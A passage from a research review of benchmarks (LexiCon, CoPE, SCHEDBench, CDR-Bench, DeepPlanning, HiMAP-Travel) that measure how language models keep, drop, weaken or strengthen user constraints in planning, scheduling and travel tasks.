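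Reminders helped Qwen3-235B much more than Llama. When the user made the model review the brief after the second and fourth turns, Qwen's failure rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, while Llama's fell only from 93.4% to 92.1%. The models' checks of their own work were also unreliable. The models were told to include a checklist of constraints with the final proposal, and 229 of the 282 stretched or broken constraints appeared on one. The models marked 223 of these as satisfied and flagged none of the 229 as a problem.

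## Planning puzzles with temporal rules added

DriftBench used language models to judge whether a plan met its constraints, and the two judges produced very different failure rates. Planning puzzles avoid this problem. Each puzzle lists every object, possible action and fact about the starting position, so a program can simulate a plan and determine exactly whether it obeys a rule.

Researchers usually write such puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format for describing tasks to planning software. A PDDL task represents each state of the world as a set of facts, such as "the green door is locked". An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it changes. A plan is valid if the agent can take each action in turn and the goal holds at the end.

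Preconditions determine which actions are possible, and a user's constraints further limit which are allowed. For example, an agent may be able to unlock a door that the user has told it to leave locked. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extends PDDL to express such constraints, including laws and operating procedures that every plan must respect even though breaking them is physically possible.

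### Constraints on the states a plan passes through

The extended language, PDDL3, has five types of constraint that involve no deadlines or clock times. The table follows the definitions in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) and adds an equivalent LTL formula for each type. The letters p and q stand for facts or combinations of facts.

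| Type | Meaning | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always p | p holds in every state | G p |
| Sometime p | p holds in at least one state | F p |
| At most once p | p holds during at most one unbroken stretch | G(p → (p W G ¬p)) |
| Sometime before p, q | If p ever holds, q held in an earlier state | ¬p W (q ∧ ¬p) |
| Sometime after p, q | Whenever p holds, q holds then or later | G(p → F q) |

The precedence constraint "sometime before" requires q to hold in a state strictly earlier than p. The response constraint "sometime after" requires q to hold in the same state as p or a later one. The distinction matters because several facts can hold in the same state. "At most once" counts unbroken stretches rather than individual steps, so a door that stays open for ten steps has been open once.

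PDDL3 also has soft constraints. The user sets a numerical penalty for violating each one, and the planner weighs these penalties against other quantities such as fuel use. The benchmarks below use only hard constraints. Gerevini and Long also limited the language to rules about states, leaving out rules about actions. This matters for one of the examples below.

### How LexiCon generates its puzzles

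Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, built a benchmark called LexiCon that adds these constraints to existing puzzles. The puzzles come from five environments: BabyAI (rooms and doors), Blocksworld (stacks of blocks), Logistics (trucks and aeroplanes), Sokoban (pushing boxes) and AlfWorld (household tasks). The generator works as follows:

1. A planning program finds a shortest plan for the puzzle without constraints.
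2. The generator picks facts at random to build a new constraint, discarding unsuitable ones. For an "always" constraint, it discards facts that are false at the start, facts that the goal contradicts and facts that already hold throughout the shortest plan.
3. It compares the new constraint with the earlier ones and rejects it if they conflict or if one makes the other redundant.
4. The planning program solves the constrained puzzle, which confirms that a solution exists and gives the length of the shortest valid plan.

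Each new constraint is meant to rule out the plan from step 1, so the shortest valid plan usually gets longer, though it may stay the same length if the puzzle has another equally short solution. This design is good at exposing dropped constraints, because a model that overlooks the constraint but otherwise plans well may return the plan that the constraint forbids.

Templates then turn the puzzle into stilted but precise English, such as "The following expression must hold in every state: 'green_door_1 is locked'". LexiCon therefore tests whether a model can plan within a clearly stated limit, but it provides little evidence of how the model would interpret a user's everyday "before" or "after".

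### The locked green door

In one BabyAI puzzle, the agent starts in room 1 and has to reach a red ball. The puzzle adds three constraints:

- The green door must always stay locked.
- The agent must be in room 1 at some point.
- If the agent is in room 1, the purple box must be in room 3 then or later.

The agent starts in room 1, so every plan meets the requirement that it be there. The starting position also triggers the rule about the box, which in effect requires the box to be in room 3 at some point.

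The constraints lengthen the shortest plan from 4 actions to 14, because the agent must detour through other doors and move the box. Mantenoglou and colleagues show three failed attempts.

| Model | Length of plan | What the model did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12 actions | Picked up the box without first walking up to it |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 actions | Tried to drop the box while facing a door instead of an empty space |
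| DeepSeek R1 | 7 actions | Never moved the box |

o3 broke a rule of the world. Its plan otherwise keeps the green door locked and puts the box in room 3, so it gives no sign that o3 misread the user's constraints. R1 made the opposite mistake. The paper names no fault in its plan except that it leaves out the box, which makes this a dropped constraint. If R1's route does work, the detour alone needs at most 7 actions, and the box accounts for the other 7 in the shortest valid plan.

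The paper attributes Claude's failure to the rule about dropping objects, which is also a rule of the world. But Claude tried to drop the box in room 2, and no later step takes it to room 3, so the plan would have broken the user's constraint even if the drop had worked. Claude may have confused the rooms and so changed the constraint, or tried to drop the box there for some other reason.

### Scores by number of constraints

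LexiCon's verifier matches each step of a model's answer to an action in the puzzle. If the wording doesn't match any action exactly, the verifier uses the one with the most similar spelling. It made such substitutions in 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plans for Sokoban puzzles with ten constraints, compared with 3% of o3's, so formatting may have contributed to some of Claude's failures.

The verifier then simulates the plan on a version of the puzzle whose rules include the constraints. It creates this version with a variant of TCORE, a compiler that Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021) describe in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*. For "the green door is always locked", the compiler blocks every action that would unlock the door. For "sometime before p, q", it adds a marker that records whether q has held, and blocks any action that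 would make p true until the marker is on. For "sometime" and "sometime after", the relevant marker must be on when the plan ends.

This method makes verification simple, but it treats the user's constraints and the rules of the world the same way. The verifier returns "invalid" both when a model tries to pick up a box it isn't facing and when it unlocks the forbidden door. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published scores how many failures involved a user's constraint.

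Mantenoglou and colleagues gave each model 30 puzzles for each environment and number of constraints. These are o3's results in Blocksworld:

| Number of constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles o3 solved with a shortest plan | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

The other reasoning models also did worse as the number of constraints grew. With ten constraints, most of them found no valid plan of any length for most puzzles. Models without a reasoning mode never found a shortest plan for a puzzle with more than one constraint.

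Longer plans could explain part of this decline. Adding constraints tends to lengthen the shortest plan, and LexiCon has no comparison group of unconstrained puzzles that need equally long plans. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are best read as a record of older models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245 of 360 difficult planning tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps. Those tasks had no added constraints and any valid plan counted, so the results don't show how the model would do on LexiCon, but they suggest that plan length is now less of an obstacle.

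Some older models hardly used the rules they were given. In *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deleted BlocksWorld's rules from the prompt, which describe how the puzzle works rather than constraints set by a user. Without them, Llama 3.1-70B's success rate fell from 38.8% to 9.8%, but Qwen2-7B's rose slightly, from 2.4% to 3.6%.

### What the verdicts reveal about a model's reading

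LexiCon calls a plan optimal if it is valid and as short as possible, suboptimal if it is valid but longer than necessary, and invalid otherwise.

A suboptimal plan may indicate that the model followed a stricter constraint than the one stated. Suppose a Logistics puzzle forbids one truck and the model avoids two. The remaining trucks may have to make extra trips, which would make the plan valid but longer than necessary. But a model that understood the rule would also produce a suboptimal plan if it searched poorly. Poor search is a plausible explanation for R1's suboptimal plans. In its written reasoning, R1 looks for any valid plan and then tries to shorten it, which may not lead to the shortest one.

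A model can produce an optimal plan even if it reads a constraint too strictly. For example, it might think that the purple box has to be in room 3 at the end, when the rule only requires the box to be there at some point. The stricter reading still allows an optimal plan of 14 actions, since an agent that has put the box in room 3 has no reason to move it again. Researchers could separate overly strict reading from poor search by showing the model finished plans and asking which ones the rule allows, since this requires no search.

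A plan may be invalid because the model weakened, dropped or shifted a constraint, but also because it made a mistake about the world or failed to reach the goal. *PlanningBench* (2026) sorts failures on a different set of planning tasks by their main cause. Omitted constraints or details account for 4.2% to 19.9% of each model's failures, while wrong calculations or assignments account for 60.9% to 83.5%. The share for omissions probably understates how often models break constraints, because a wrong assignment can break one too. For example, a model might remember that a room is unavailable on Monday but still schedule a meeting there that day because it gets the date wrong.

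### One added sentence in ordinary English

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoPE, a benchmark with hand-written constraints. It covers BlocksWorld and CoinCollector, in which an agent searches a house for a coin. Annotators wrote 100 constraints for each environment, averaging about 16 words, and paired each constraint with a suitable puzzle.

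CoPE divides constraints into four categories. The examples below modify a BlocksWorld puzzle in which a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them. The user wants the red and blue blocks reversed. Without a constraint, this takes four actions: lift red, put it on the table, lift blue, and stack it on red.

| Category | Example | Length of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | All three blocks start on the table | 2 actions |
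| Goal | The user wants all three blocks on the table | 2 actions |
| Action | Whenever the agent moves red, its next move must be of yellow | 6 actions |
| State | No stack may be more than one block high | No plan exists |

Only the action and state examples are constraints in the sense used so far, because a new starting position or goal gives the model a different task. CoPE's overall scores measure how well models handle an extra sentence across all four categories combined.

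The rule about moving the yellow block "immediately after" the red one is a useful test of interpretation because BlocksWorld has no single "move" action. The agent moves a block by lifting it and then placing it, and its arm can hold only one block at a time.

| Reading | A plan that follows it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Finish moving red, then move yellow at once | Put red on the table, lift yellow and put it back, stack blue on red | None |
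| Move yellow at some point after red | Put red on the table, stack blue on red, lift yellow and put it back | Weakened |
| No rule about yellow | Put red on the table, stack blue on red | Dropped |
| Lift yellow directly after lifting red | None, because the arm is still holding red | Strengthened |

The correct and weakened readings both lead to six-action plans, so plan length doesn't distinguish them. A model with the weakened reading may also choose the correct order by luck. The overly literal reading forbids lifting the red block, which the user's goal requires.

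This rule is also awkward to write formally. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* argues that rules about actions are hard to express naturally as constraints on states, and Huang and colleagues note that PDDL3's constraint syntax alone cannot express such rules. A translator can instead add a new fact, such as "yellow must move next", and make the other actions depend on it. Omitting this condition from even one action may weaken the rule.

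Two encodings of the same rule can differ in meaning. One CoPE constraint says, "You must visit the corridor before the pantry." The annotators' PDDL version bars the agent from the pantry until it has visited the corridor, so an agent that never enters the pantry can skip the corridor too. But the instructions for translating such rules into LTL produce ¬pantry U corridor, which requires a visit to the corridor even if the agent never enters the pantry. The difference has no effect in this puzzle because the agent must enter the pantry to get the coin. If the coin were elsewhere, the LTL version would be stricter than the PDDL version.

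### Models as planners and as formalisers

Huang and colleagues tested models as planners, which write the plan themselves, and as formalisers, which translate the request into a formal language that a solver then uses to search for a plan.

The experiments covered four formal languages: standard PDDL, PDDL3, LTL and SMT. In the SMT tests, the model wrote a program that called a solver for logical and numerical conditions. In some tests, the model first translated the puzzle without the constraint, then edited the result to add it. A validator checked every plan against the annotators' own PDDL. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the constraint and then with it.

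| Method | Gemini-3-Flash, BlocksWorld | Gemini-3-Flash, CoinCollector | DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking), BlocksWorld | DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking), CoinCollector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 98 → 59 | 93 → 57 | 92 → 48 | 84 → 48 |
| PDDL, written at once | 97 → 60 | 90 → 52 | 65 → 39 | 52 → 23 |
| PDDL, edited to add the constraint | 97 → 74 | 88 → 57 | 66 → 37 | 58 → 38 |
| PDDL3, written at once | 95 → 58 | 93 → 48 | 71 → 39 | 50 → 24 |
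| SMT, written at once | 42 → 24 | 75 → 40 | 4 → 2 | 36 → 24 |
| LTL | not tested | 97 → 36 | not tested | 95 → 35 |

The paper concludes that one added sentence roughly halves performance. This fits many of the results, but the loss depends on the method. Gemini's score fell by about a quarter when it edited PDDL in BlocksWorld and by nearly two thirds when it wrote LTL in CoinCollector. The LTL tests also left out constraints on the starting position.

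The formaliser results are better evidence of how models handle constraints, because the solver does the searching. The clearest case is a version of BlocksWorld with meaningless names such as "action3" and "object1". When Gemini wrote the PDDL in one pass, it solved all 100 of these puzzles without the added constraint and only 31 with it. Since its translations all worked without the constraint, the drop probably comes from mistakes in translating it. When Gemini instead edited its translation to add the constraint, it solved 55. As a planner, it solved 88 without the constraint and 25 with it, but poor search could explain part of that drop.

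Some weak models scored higher with the added sentence than without it. For instance, when Qwen3-32B used SMT and could correct errors that the program reported, its score was 2% without the sentence and 13% with it. This may be because some constraints made the puzzles easier, as the examples about the starting position and goal do. Some puzzles also had no solution, so if the scoring gave credit for finding no plan, a translation that was far too strict could have earned a point.

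Huang and colleagues also considered whether a wrong translation might produce a correct plan by chance. They inspected 20 samples, found no such cases and called the rate negligible. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. If 10% of the translations had this fault, a random sample of 20 would still contain none about 12% of the time.

### Which constraint errors CoPE reveals

For CoinCollector, the paper reports separate counts of syntax and semantic errors but does not break either group down by specific mistake. Some of the mistakes it describes correspond to the five classes of constraint error.

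| What went wrong | Likely class |
|---|---|
| The PDDL3 translation had no constraints section | Dropped, unless the model encoded the rule elsewhere |
| The PDDL translation lacked a fact needed to track the rule | Dropped or weakened |
| The translation misstated the rule | Any class, depending on the mistake |
| The model's own plan broke the added rule | Weakened, dropped or shifted, or a planning mistake |
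| The model gave a plan for an impossible puzzle | Weakened, dropped or shifted, or a mistake about the world |
| The translation had a syntax error | None, because the solver had nothing to interpret |
| The plan broke a precondition | None, because this is a rule of the world |

Strengthened and invented constraints are hard to find in this list because checking the plan catches them only when they leave the solver with no plan. CoPE also accepts valid plans of any length, so it would not flag a plan that these constraints made longer than necessary.

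### Measuring which orderings survive translation

*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later study with newer models, examined the translations directly. The team wrote 600 scheduling tasks with 5 to 100 actions, some of which had to finish before others could start. They compared planners with two kinds of formaliser. One wrote PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL with durations, and the other wrote input for CP-SAT, a scheduling solver that accepts precedence constraints directly. The results are averages across four models.

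| Measure | PDDL2.1 | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Required orderings that appeared in the translation | 10.35% | 99.16% |
| Orderings in the translation that the task required | 7.42% | 99.14% |
| Tasks with a correct plan | 5.17% | 94.20% |

Models working as planners got 39.29% of the tasks right. The measures of orderings cover both required orderings missing from the translation, which are dropped constraints, and orderings the task did not require, which make the schedule stricter. In a separate set of kitchen tasks, the PDDL2.1 formalisers sometimes forced independent jobs to run one after another. The test required the plan to finish in the shortest possible time, so it caught these errors when they lengthened the schedule.

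The models evidently understood most of the orderings but lost them when they wrote PDDL2.1 themselves. When Zhang and colleagues instead had the models write a simple list of actions, durations and orderings, which an ordinary program converted into PDDL2.1, the share of correct plans rose from 0.1% to 79.3%. In PDDL2.1, one ordering requires several matching pieces: a fact that records that the earlier action has finished, an effect that makes this fact true, and a precondition on the later action. An error in any piece can remove the constraint.

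Models can also lose constraints when a task changes partway through. In the kitchen tasks, the CP-SAT formalisers produced correct plans 98.8% of the time when the task stayed fixed. When new events changed the task and the models had to rewrite the whole specification after each one, the rate fell to 46.1%. It rose to 84.5% when the models updated only the constraints that the event affected and the system preserved the record of finished and running actions.

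## One scheduling problem described in several wordings

A program can inspect the constraints in a formaliser's translation, but a model that writes a schedule directly produces no translation. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tests such models indirectly, by describing the same problem in different wordings and comparing how many constraints the schedules break. If a model preserves the constraints, its schedules should be equally valid for every wording, so a change in the number of broken constraints shows that the wording affected the result.

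Differences between a model's schedules for different versions of the request are evidence of a problem, but a model can pass this test and still misread the request. If it drops the same rule from every version, its schedules will be wrong in the same way each time.

### From scheduling data to English

The benchmark contains 1,132 problems from public collections that researchers use to test scheduling software. The problems include factory jobs, projects, university timetables and nurse rosters. The average number of constraints per problem ranges from about 30 in one group of nurse rosters to 740 in one group of projects.

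A conventional program writes the text, so no language model can change the meaning along the way. The program works as follows:

1. It splits the original data into separate entries, such as a resource limit or a precedence constraint.
2. It picks a sentence template for each entry.
3. It fills in names from a theme, such as film production or logistics.
4. It arranges the entries in some order.

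Separate random seeds control the templates, theme and order, so the program can change one and keep the others fixed. Two annotators compared 100 of the texts with the original data and found no errors in meaning.

The project problems state precedence in several ways. One template is "A must completely finish before B is allowed to commence", and another is "B is restricted from starting until A has concluded". Both correspond to the same arrow in a precedence graph, but the second names the later activity first. A model that ordered activities by when they are mentioned would reverse the constraint in the second wording. The factory problems are more explicit because they number the steps of each job and state separately that each step must wait for the previous one.

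In one group of nurse rosters, "must" and "is required" mark hard constraints, while "should avoid" and "is penalized for" mark soft ones. The soft constraints also come with numerical penalties, so the rosters don't test whether a model can recognise a preference from the word "should" alone, as it would have to do with most everyday requests.

### Changing the order, theme or phrasing

For a matched set of 470 problems, Sharma and Sharma wrote a plain version, one with the constraints reordered, one with a new theme, one with different phrasing and one with all three changes. They counted the hard constraints each schedule broke and divided by the number of entries in the schedule. This violation rate can reveal changes even in models that almost never produce a fully valid schedule.

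They compared the versions problem by problem and ignored whether the rate went up or down. Otherwise, improvements on some problems would have cancelled out losses on others.

To measure how much the rate varies from one random rewording to another, they also generated three versions of each kind of change for 150 of the problems, such as three different shuffles of the constraints. They counted a change as larger than this noise only if a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two medians was entirely above zero.

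The noise is partly an effect of wording too, since a second shuffle also changes the order. A result within the noise therefore shows only that rewording the plain version made no clear extra difference, not that the model ignores wording.

Constraint order had the clearest effect, exceeding the noise for five of the 13 models. The table shows medians for these five and for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study.

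| Model | Violations per entry, plain version | Change after shuffling | Change between two shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.272 | 0.116 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.214 | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.072 | 0.045 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.143 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.143 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For Llama 4 Maverick, the change amounts to about 12 more or fewer violations in a schedule with 100 entries. New phrasing caused a change larger than the noise only for this model, with a median of 0.068 compared with 0.055 between two rephrasings. A new theme did not cause a change larger than the noise for any model.

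Studies of writing instructions disagree about whether the order of constraints matters. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that models do better when the hardest constraints come first. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested prompts with 2 to 12 constraints and found that a constraint's position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models followed it. This second result is compatible with Sharma and Sharma's, because reordering can change the outcome of individual problems without consistently favouring constraints at the beginning or end.

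With all three changes together, the average share of valid schedules on the matched problems fell from 26.1% to 21.5%. GPT-5.5's share fell much further, from 84.0% to 61.5%, although its median violation rate barely moved with any single change. Both can be true because one violation makes a long schedule invalid, and a median can stay the same when results worsen on a minority of problems.

GPT-5.5 did worse mainly on the projects. Its share of valid schedules fell from 82% to 20% for projects with one way of doing each activity and from 89% to 53% for those with a choice, but stayed at 98% for factory jobs. The varied precedence sentences may be responsible, since the factory problems use numbered steps instead. However, the combined version also changes the names and the order, so the drop can't be attributed to any one change.

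GPT-5.5 is also the newest model in the study, which does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The strongest models were the least sensitive to order, so these newer ones may be more consistent. GPT-5.5's results on the projects are a good reason to test whether they are.

### Misreading and failed search

On the full set of 1,132 problems, with all three kinds of variation, GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules 55.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came second with 29.5%, and the average across the 13 models was 15.2%.

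| Family | Problems | Valid schedules, GPT-5.5 | Valid schedules, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs on shared machines | 262 | 98.1% | 14.5% |
| Projects, one way to do each activity | 400 | 22.0% | 3.5% |
| Projects, a choice of ways | 300 | 56.7% | 17.5% |
| Nurse rosters for 28 days | 69 | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Nurse rosters for 7 days | 80 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| University timetables | 21 | 4.8% | 1.1% |

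These scores alone don't show that the models misread the constraints. The prompt barred them from using tools or solvers and from writing anything except the schedule. A model that doesn't reason before it answers therefore had to produce a long list of start times without writing out any intermediate steps.

Running every step one at a time would give a valid factory schedule, but a very long one, and the prompt's goal was the shortest schedule possible. To shorten it, the model has to overlap jobs while keeping track of every machine. It can interpret every rule correctly and still assign two jobs to one machine at the same time. Timetables and rosters are harder still, because finding any valid schedule may require a search.

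*TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on much smaller problems. It gave them conversations about projects with only two people and three tasks, so that the difficulty would not come mainly from search. GPT-4.1 found the right answer 10.2% of the time when it answered directly and 57.7% when it wrote out its reasoning. The constraints were the same in both cases, so an inability to understand the wording can't explain most of its failures when it answered directly.

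Sharma and Sharma also ran a small experiment in which nine models wrote code to solve the problems. GPT-5.4's share of valid schedules rose from 8.5% to 39.6% on the matched set, and from 0% to 100% on factory jobs. The code must have captured enough of the factory rules to produce valid schedules, so GPT-5.4's earlier failures on those jobs probably came from trouble searching for a schedule or keeping track of it rather than from misreading the rules.

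Even with code, GPT-5.4 still produced no valid seven-day nurse rosters. Those problems specify the exact number of staff for each shift. Code that treated the numbers as minimums would weaken the constraint and could produce invalid rosters, but so could an ordinary programming error. Qwen3.5-27B did worse overall with code, falling from 34.7% to 14.6%.

Comparing a model's scores across the two versions gives better evidence of how well it reads the constraints than the raw scores do, because both versions have the same valid schedules and are equally hard for a solver. A model that extracted the same constraints from each and then searched in the same way would do equally well on both. But the wording can also affect the search. If a model schedules jobs in the order the text lists them, shuffling the list will change its schedule even if it extracts every constraint correctly. Sharma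 and Sharma therefore limit their claims to the models' final behaviour.

The violation count also doesn't show what kind of error the model made. In one of the film-themed problems, the first step of a scene takes 12 hours. Suppose a model starts that step at hour 0 and the second step at hour 10. It may have dropped the rule that the first step must finish before the second starts, or weakened it to require only that the first step has started. It may also have understood the rule but lost track of the time. If it had strengthened the rule to require the second step to start exactly at hour 12, the schedule would pass despite the error.

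In the plain version, all of Claude Haiku 4.5's valid schedules were 28-day rosters. They met the hard constraints but did badly on the soft constraints (the preferences), with a median penalty 616% above the best known result. The model may have treated "should" as something it could ignore, or it may have failed to find a better roster.

Looking at the constraints a model writes down can settle such questions. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, asked three models to translate 11 well-known puzzles into MiniZinc, a language for describing constraints to a solver. When they gave the puzzles new settings, the number of translations that represented the right problem fell from 11 to 8 for Claude 4, from 9 to 6 for GPT-4 and from 10 to 8 for DeepSeek-R1.

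The translations contained several kinds of constraint error. In one puzzle, GPT-4 weakened the rule that the distances between all pairs of beacons must differ by applying it only to neighbouring beacons. In a version of another puzzle with police officers instead of shop workers, all three models dropped a rule that each officer must receive visits from different people. In a version about an art gallery with a distracting sentence added, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 invented a reserved area.

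Scores fell further with such sentences, to between 2 and 5 of the 11 puzzles. This larger drop is weaker evidence of misreading because some of the added sentences could reasonably change the task. One mentioned wanting to "maximise" the number of items a knapsack can hold. The models are also old, and each had only one attempt.

### Instructions that depend on order

In the scheduling problems, the order of the sentences should make no difference. *CDR-Bench* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the user specifies the order of the steps and changing it changes the result. In its 3,462 tasks, models clean up text, for instance by removing email addresses and then keeping the document only if it is still long enough. A model that checked the length first could keep a document that is too short once the addresses are removed.

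A program carries out each set of instructions to produce the correct answer. The model succeeds if its answer to at least one of three phrasings matches the correct one, ignoring minor differences in spacing. The results below are for GPT-5.4 without a reasoning mode.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One change to the text | 30.3% |
| Several changes in a fixed order | 22.7% |
| Several changes in an order that affects the result | 14.0% |
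| The same changes, correct in every tested order | 4.9% |

The low score for a single change shows how strict the matching is, so most failures on the longer tasks may not be mistakes about order. The position of a length check or similar filter also affected the score. GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.0% of the time when the filter came first and 15.0% when it came last. Part of this gap arises because a model that rejects a document at the first step only has to return the original text.

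Better evidence about order comes from 1,208 wrong answers that three models gave when the instructions swapped the usual order of two steps. Of these, 59.4% were closer to the result of the usual order and 38.6% to the result of the requested order. This suggests that models sometimes fall back on a familiar sequence, although GPT-5.4's split was more even, at 55.4% to 43.1%. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a programming agent running on Devstral-small. The agent tended to write a test that reproduced a bug before fixing the bug, even when told to fix it first.

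Models can be very reliable when the required order is familiar. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. The rules included verifying a customer's identity before disclosing information and screening a transfer before making it. In three setups, the agents never broke these ordering rules in 144 relevant conversations per setup. They broke them five times in another setup, where they had to search for the bank's policy instead of having it in the prompt.

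The bank agents did much worse with dates. They correctly handled only 67% to 71% of requests to withdraw from a loan, and their errors often came from miscounting the 14-day limit.

*MANTRA* (2026) also reports that agents rarely make the right tool calls in the wrong order. In 76% of its failed checks, a call the rules depended on was missing. But a missing call can also break a precedence constraint, for instance when an agent transfers money without screening the recipient.

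## Travel, shopping and household tasks with many constraints

People who ask an agent to book a trip or fill a shopping cart usually state several constraints, such as a budget, a departure time and a type of hotel. An agent can meet nearly all of them and still return a plan the user can't accept. Benchmarks built on such requests mostly score an agent by checking which constraints its plan breaks.

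### Trips and shopping carts

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPlanning*, wrote 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. The agent uses tools to search a fixed database of trains, hotels and attractions, or of products and coupons. For travel it writes a minute-by-minute itinerary with itemised costs, and for shopping it fills a cart. The team built each task from its constraints:

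1. They chose a basic task, such as a destination and dates.
2. They added the user's requirements, such as a flight that leaves after 7:00 am.
3. They added obstacles that the agent can discover only by searching, such as an attraction that closes on the planned day.
4. They adjusted the database so that exactly one best solution exists.
5. A language model turned the requirements into a conversational request, and people checked that it was clear and solvable.

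The requirements exist as structured data before anyone writes the request, so a program can check a plan against them. For travel, a language model first converts the itinerary into a fixed format, and an error in this conversion could make a correct plan fail.

The commonsense score is the share of eight aspects of a workable trip, including opening hours, travel times and correct sums, that the plan gets right. The personalised score is 1 if the plan meets every requirement the user stated and 0 otherwise. Case accuracy counts only plans that are perfect on both. The results below come from the leaderboard on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page, which the team updated in March 2026.

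| Model | Average commonsense score | Plans that met every stated requirement | Plans with no fault at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 57.7% | 5.9% |

The models broke the user's limits much less often than their case accuracy suggests. GPT-5.2 met every stated requirement in 83.3% of its plans, but 48.3% of all its plans met those requirements and still failed on something else, such as a museum's opening hours. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on the stated requirements, so its large lead in case accuracy comes entirely from planning more workable trips.

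The personalised score also doesn't show how many requirements a failed plan broke, or why. Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the agent sometimes looked up a price correctly and then wrote a different one in the itinerary. This error can put a plan over budget even when the agent interpreted the budget correctly.

In the shopping tasks, the agent must find the cheapest combination of suitable products and coupons. A program then compares the agent's cart with the one correct cart. Claude Opus 4.6 found 85.3% of the right products on average, but only 56.2% of its carts were entirely right.

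### From most constraints to all of them

Arithmetic explains much of the gap between these scores. Suppose a request has n constraints and the agent satisfies each with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that success or failure on one constraint does not change the probability of satisfying the others, the agent satisfies all of them with probability pⁿ.

| Success on each constraint | 5 constraints | 12 constraints | 20 constraints |
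|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 28% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 54% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 89% | 82% |

If failures are independent, an agent that satisfies each constraint 95% of the time fails nearly half of all requests with 12 constraints. If they aren't independent, the failure rate can be as low as 5%, when all the failures fall in the same requests, or as high as 60% (12 × 5%), when each failed request breaks exactly one constraint.

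Failures can cluster in the same request because one misunderstanding breaks several constraints, or because some requests are harder. They can also spread out across requests when constraints compete. For example, an agent that pays for the hotel the user wanted may have too little money left for the flight.

The average scores in DeepPlanning don't show whether a model's mistakes are spread across many plans or concentrated in a few. If meeting each of the eight commonsense aspects and the stated requirements were independent, GPT-5.2 would produce a faultless plan at most 0.885⁸ × 0.833 = 31% of the time, close to its actual 35%. The same calculation gives Claude Opus 4.6 at most 24%, but it reached 61.5%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in fewer plans.

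### A trip budget over five days

Some constraints, such as budgets, apply to a whole plan rather than to one choice in it. Bui, Li and Liu (2026), in *HiMAP-Travel*, compared how two designs handle budgets on TravelPlanner, an older benchmark of three-, five- and seven-day trips. The first is a sequential planner that works through the trip day by day in a single growing conversation. The second is their own system, in which a coordinator assigns the days to separate agents that work in parallel, and a program outside the model rejects any choice that would take the total over budget.

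| Five-day trips | Sequential planner within budget | HiMAP-Travel within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 98% | 99% |
| Day 3 | 76% | 95% |
| Day 5 | 42% | 91% |

The controlled experiments used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which the team trained on 45 TravelPlanner requests with a context window of 8,192 tokens. The paper does not specify which model produced the daily figures. Much larger models may keep to a budget better.

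Bui and colleagues attribute the decline to constraint drift, meaning that the model pays less attention to the budget as search results accumulate. But the budget covers the whole trip, and they don't explain how they judge a single day against it. If they compare the spending so far with the whole budget, later days are harder even for an agent whose attention to the budget stays constant. Suppose the user allows 2,000 dollars for a five-day trip and the agent spends 450 every day. That is 50 dollars a day too much, but the total is still within budget after day 4, at 1,800 dollars, and exceeds it only on day 5, at 2,250.

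The parallel system shortens each agent's context and also enforces the budget, so its better results don't settle the question. On 180 requests, the full system met all of TravelPlanner's constraints 52.8% of the time. This fell to 43.2% without the program that enforces the budget and to 45.6% without parallel planning, so both parts seem to help.

Dividing a budget among agents can also make the user's constraint stricter. If the coordinator splits 2,000 dollars into five fixed daily limits of 400, it rules out a trip that costs 600 dollars on the first day and 250 on each of the others, even though the total is only 1,600. Bui and colleagues avoid this by treating the daily amounts as hints and enforcing only the total.

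### Constraints that emerge during the task

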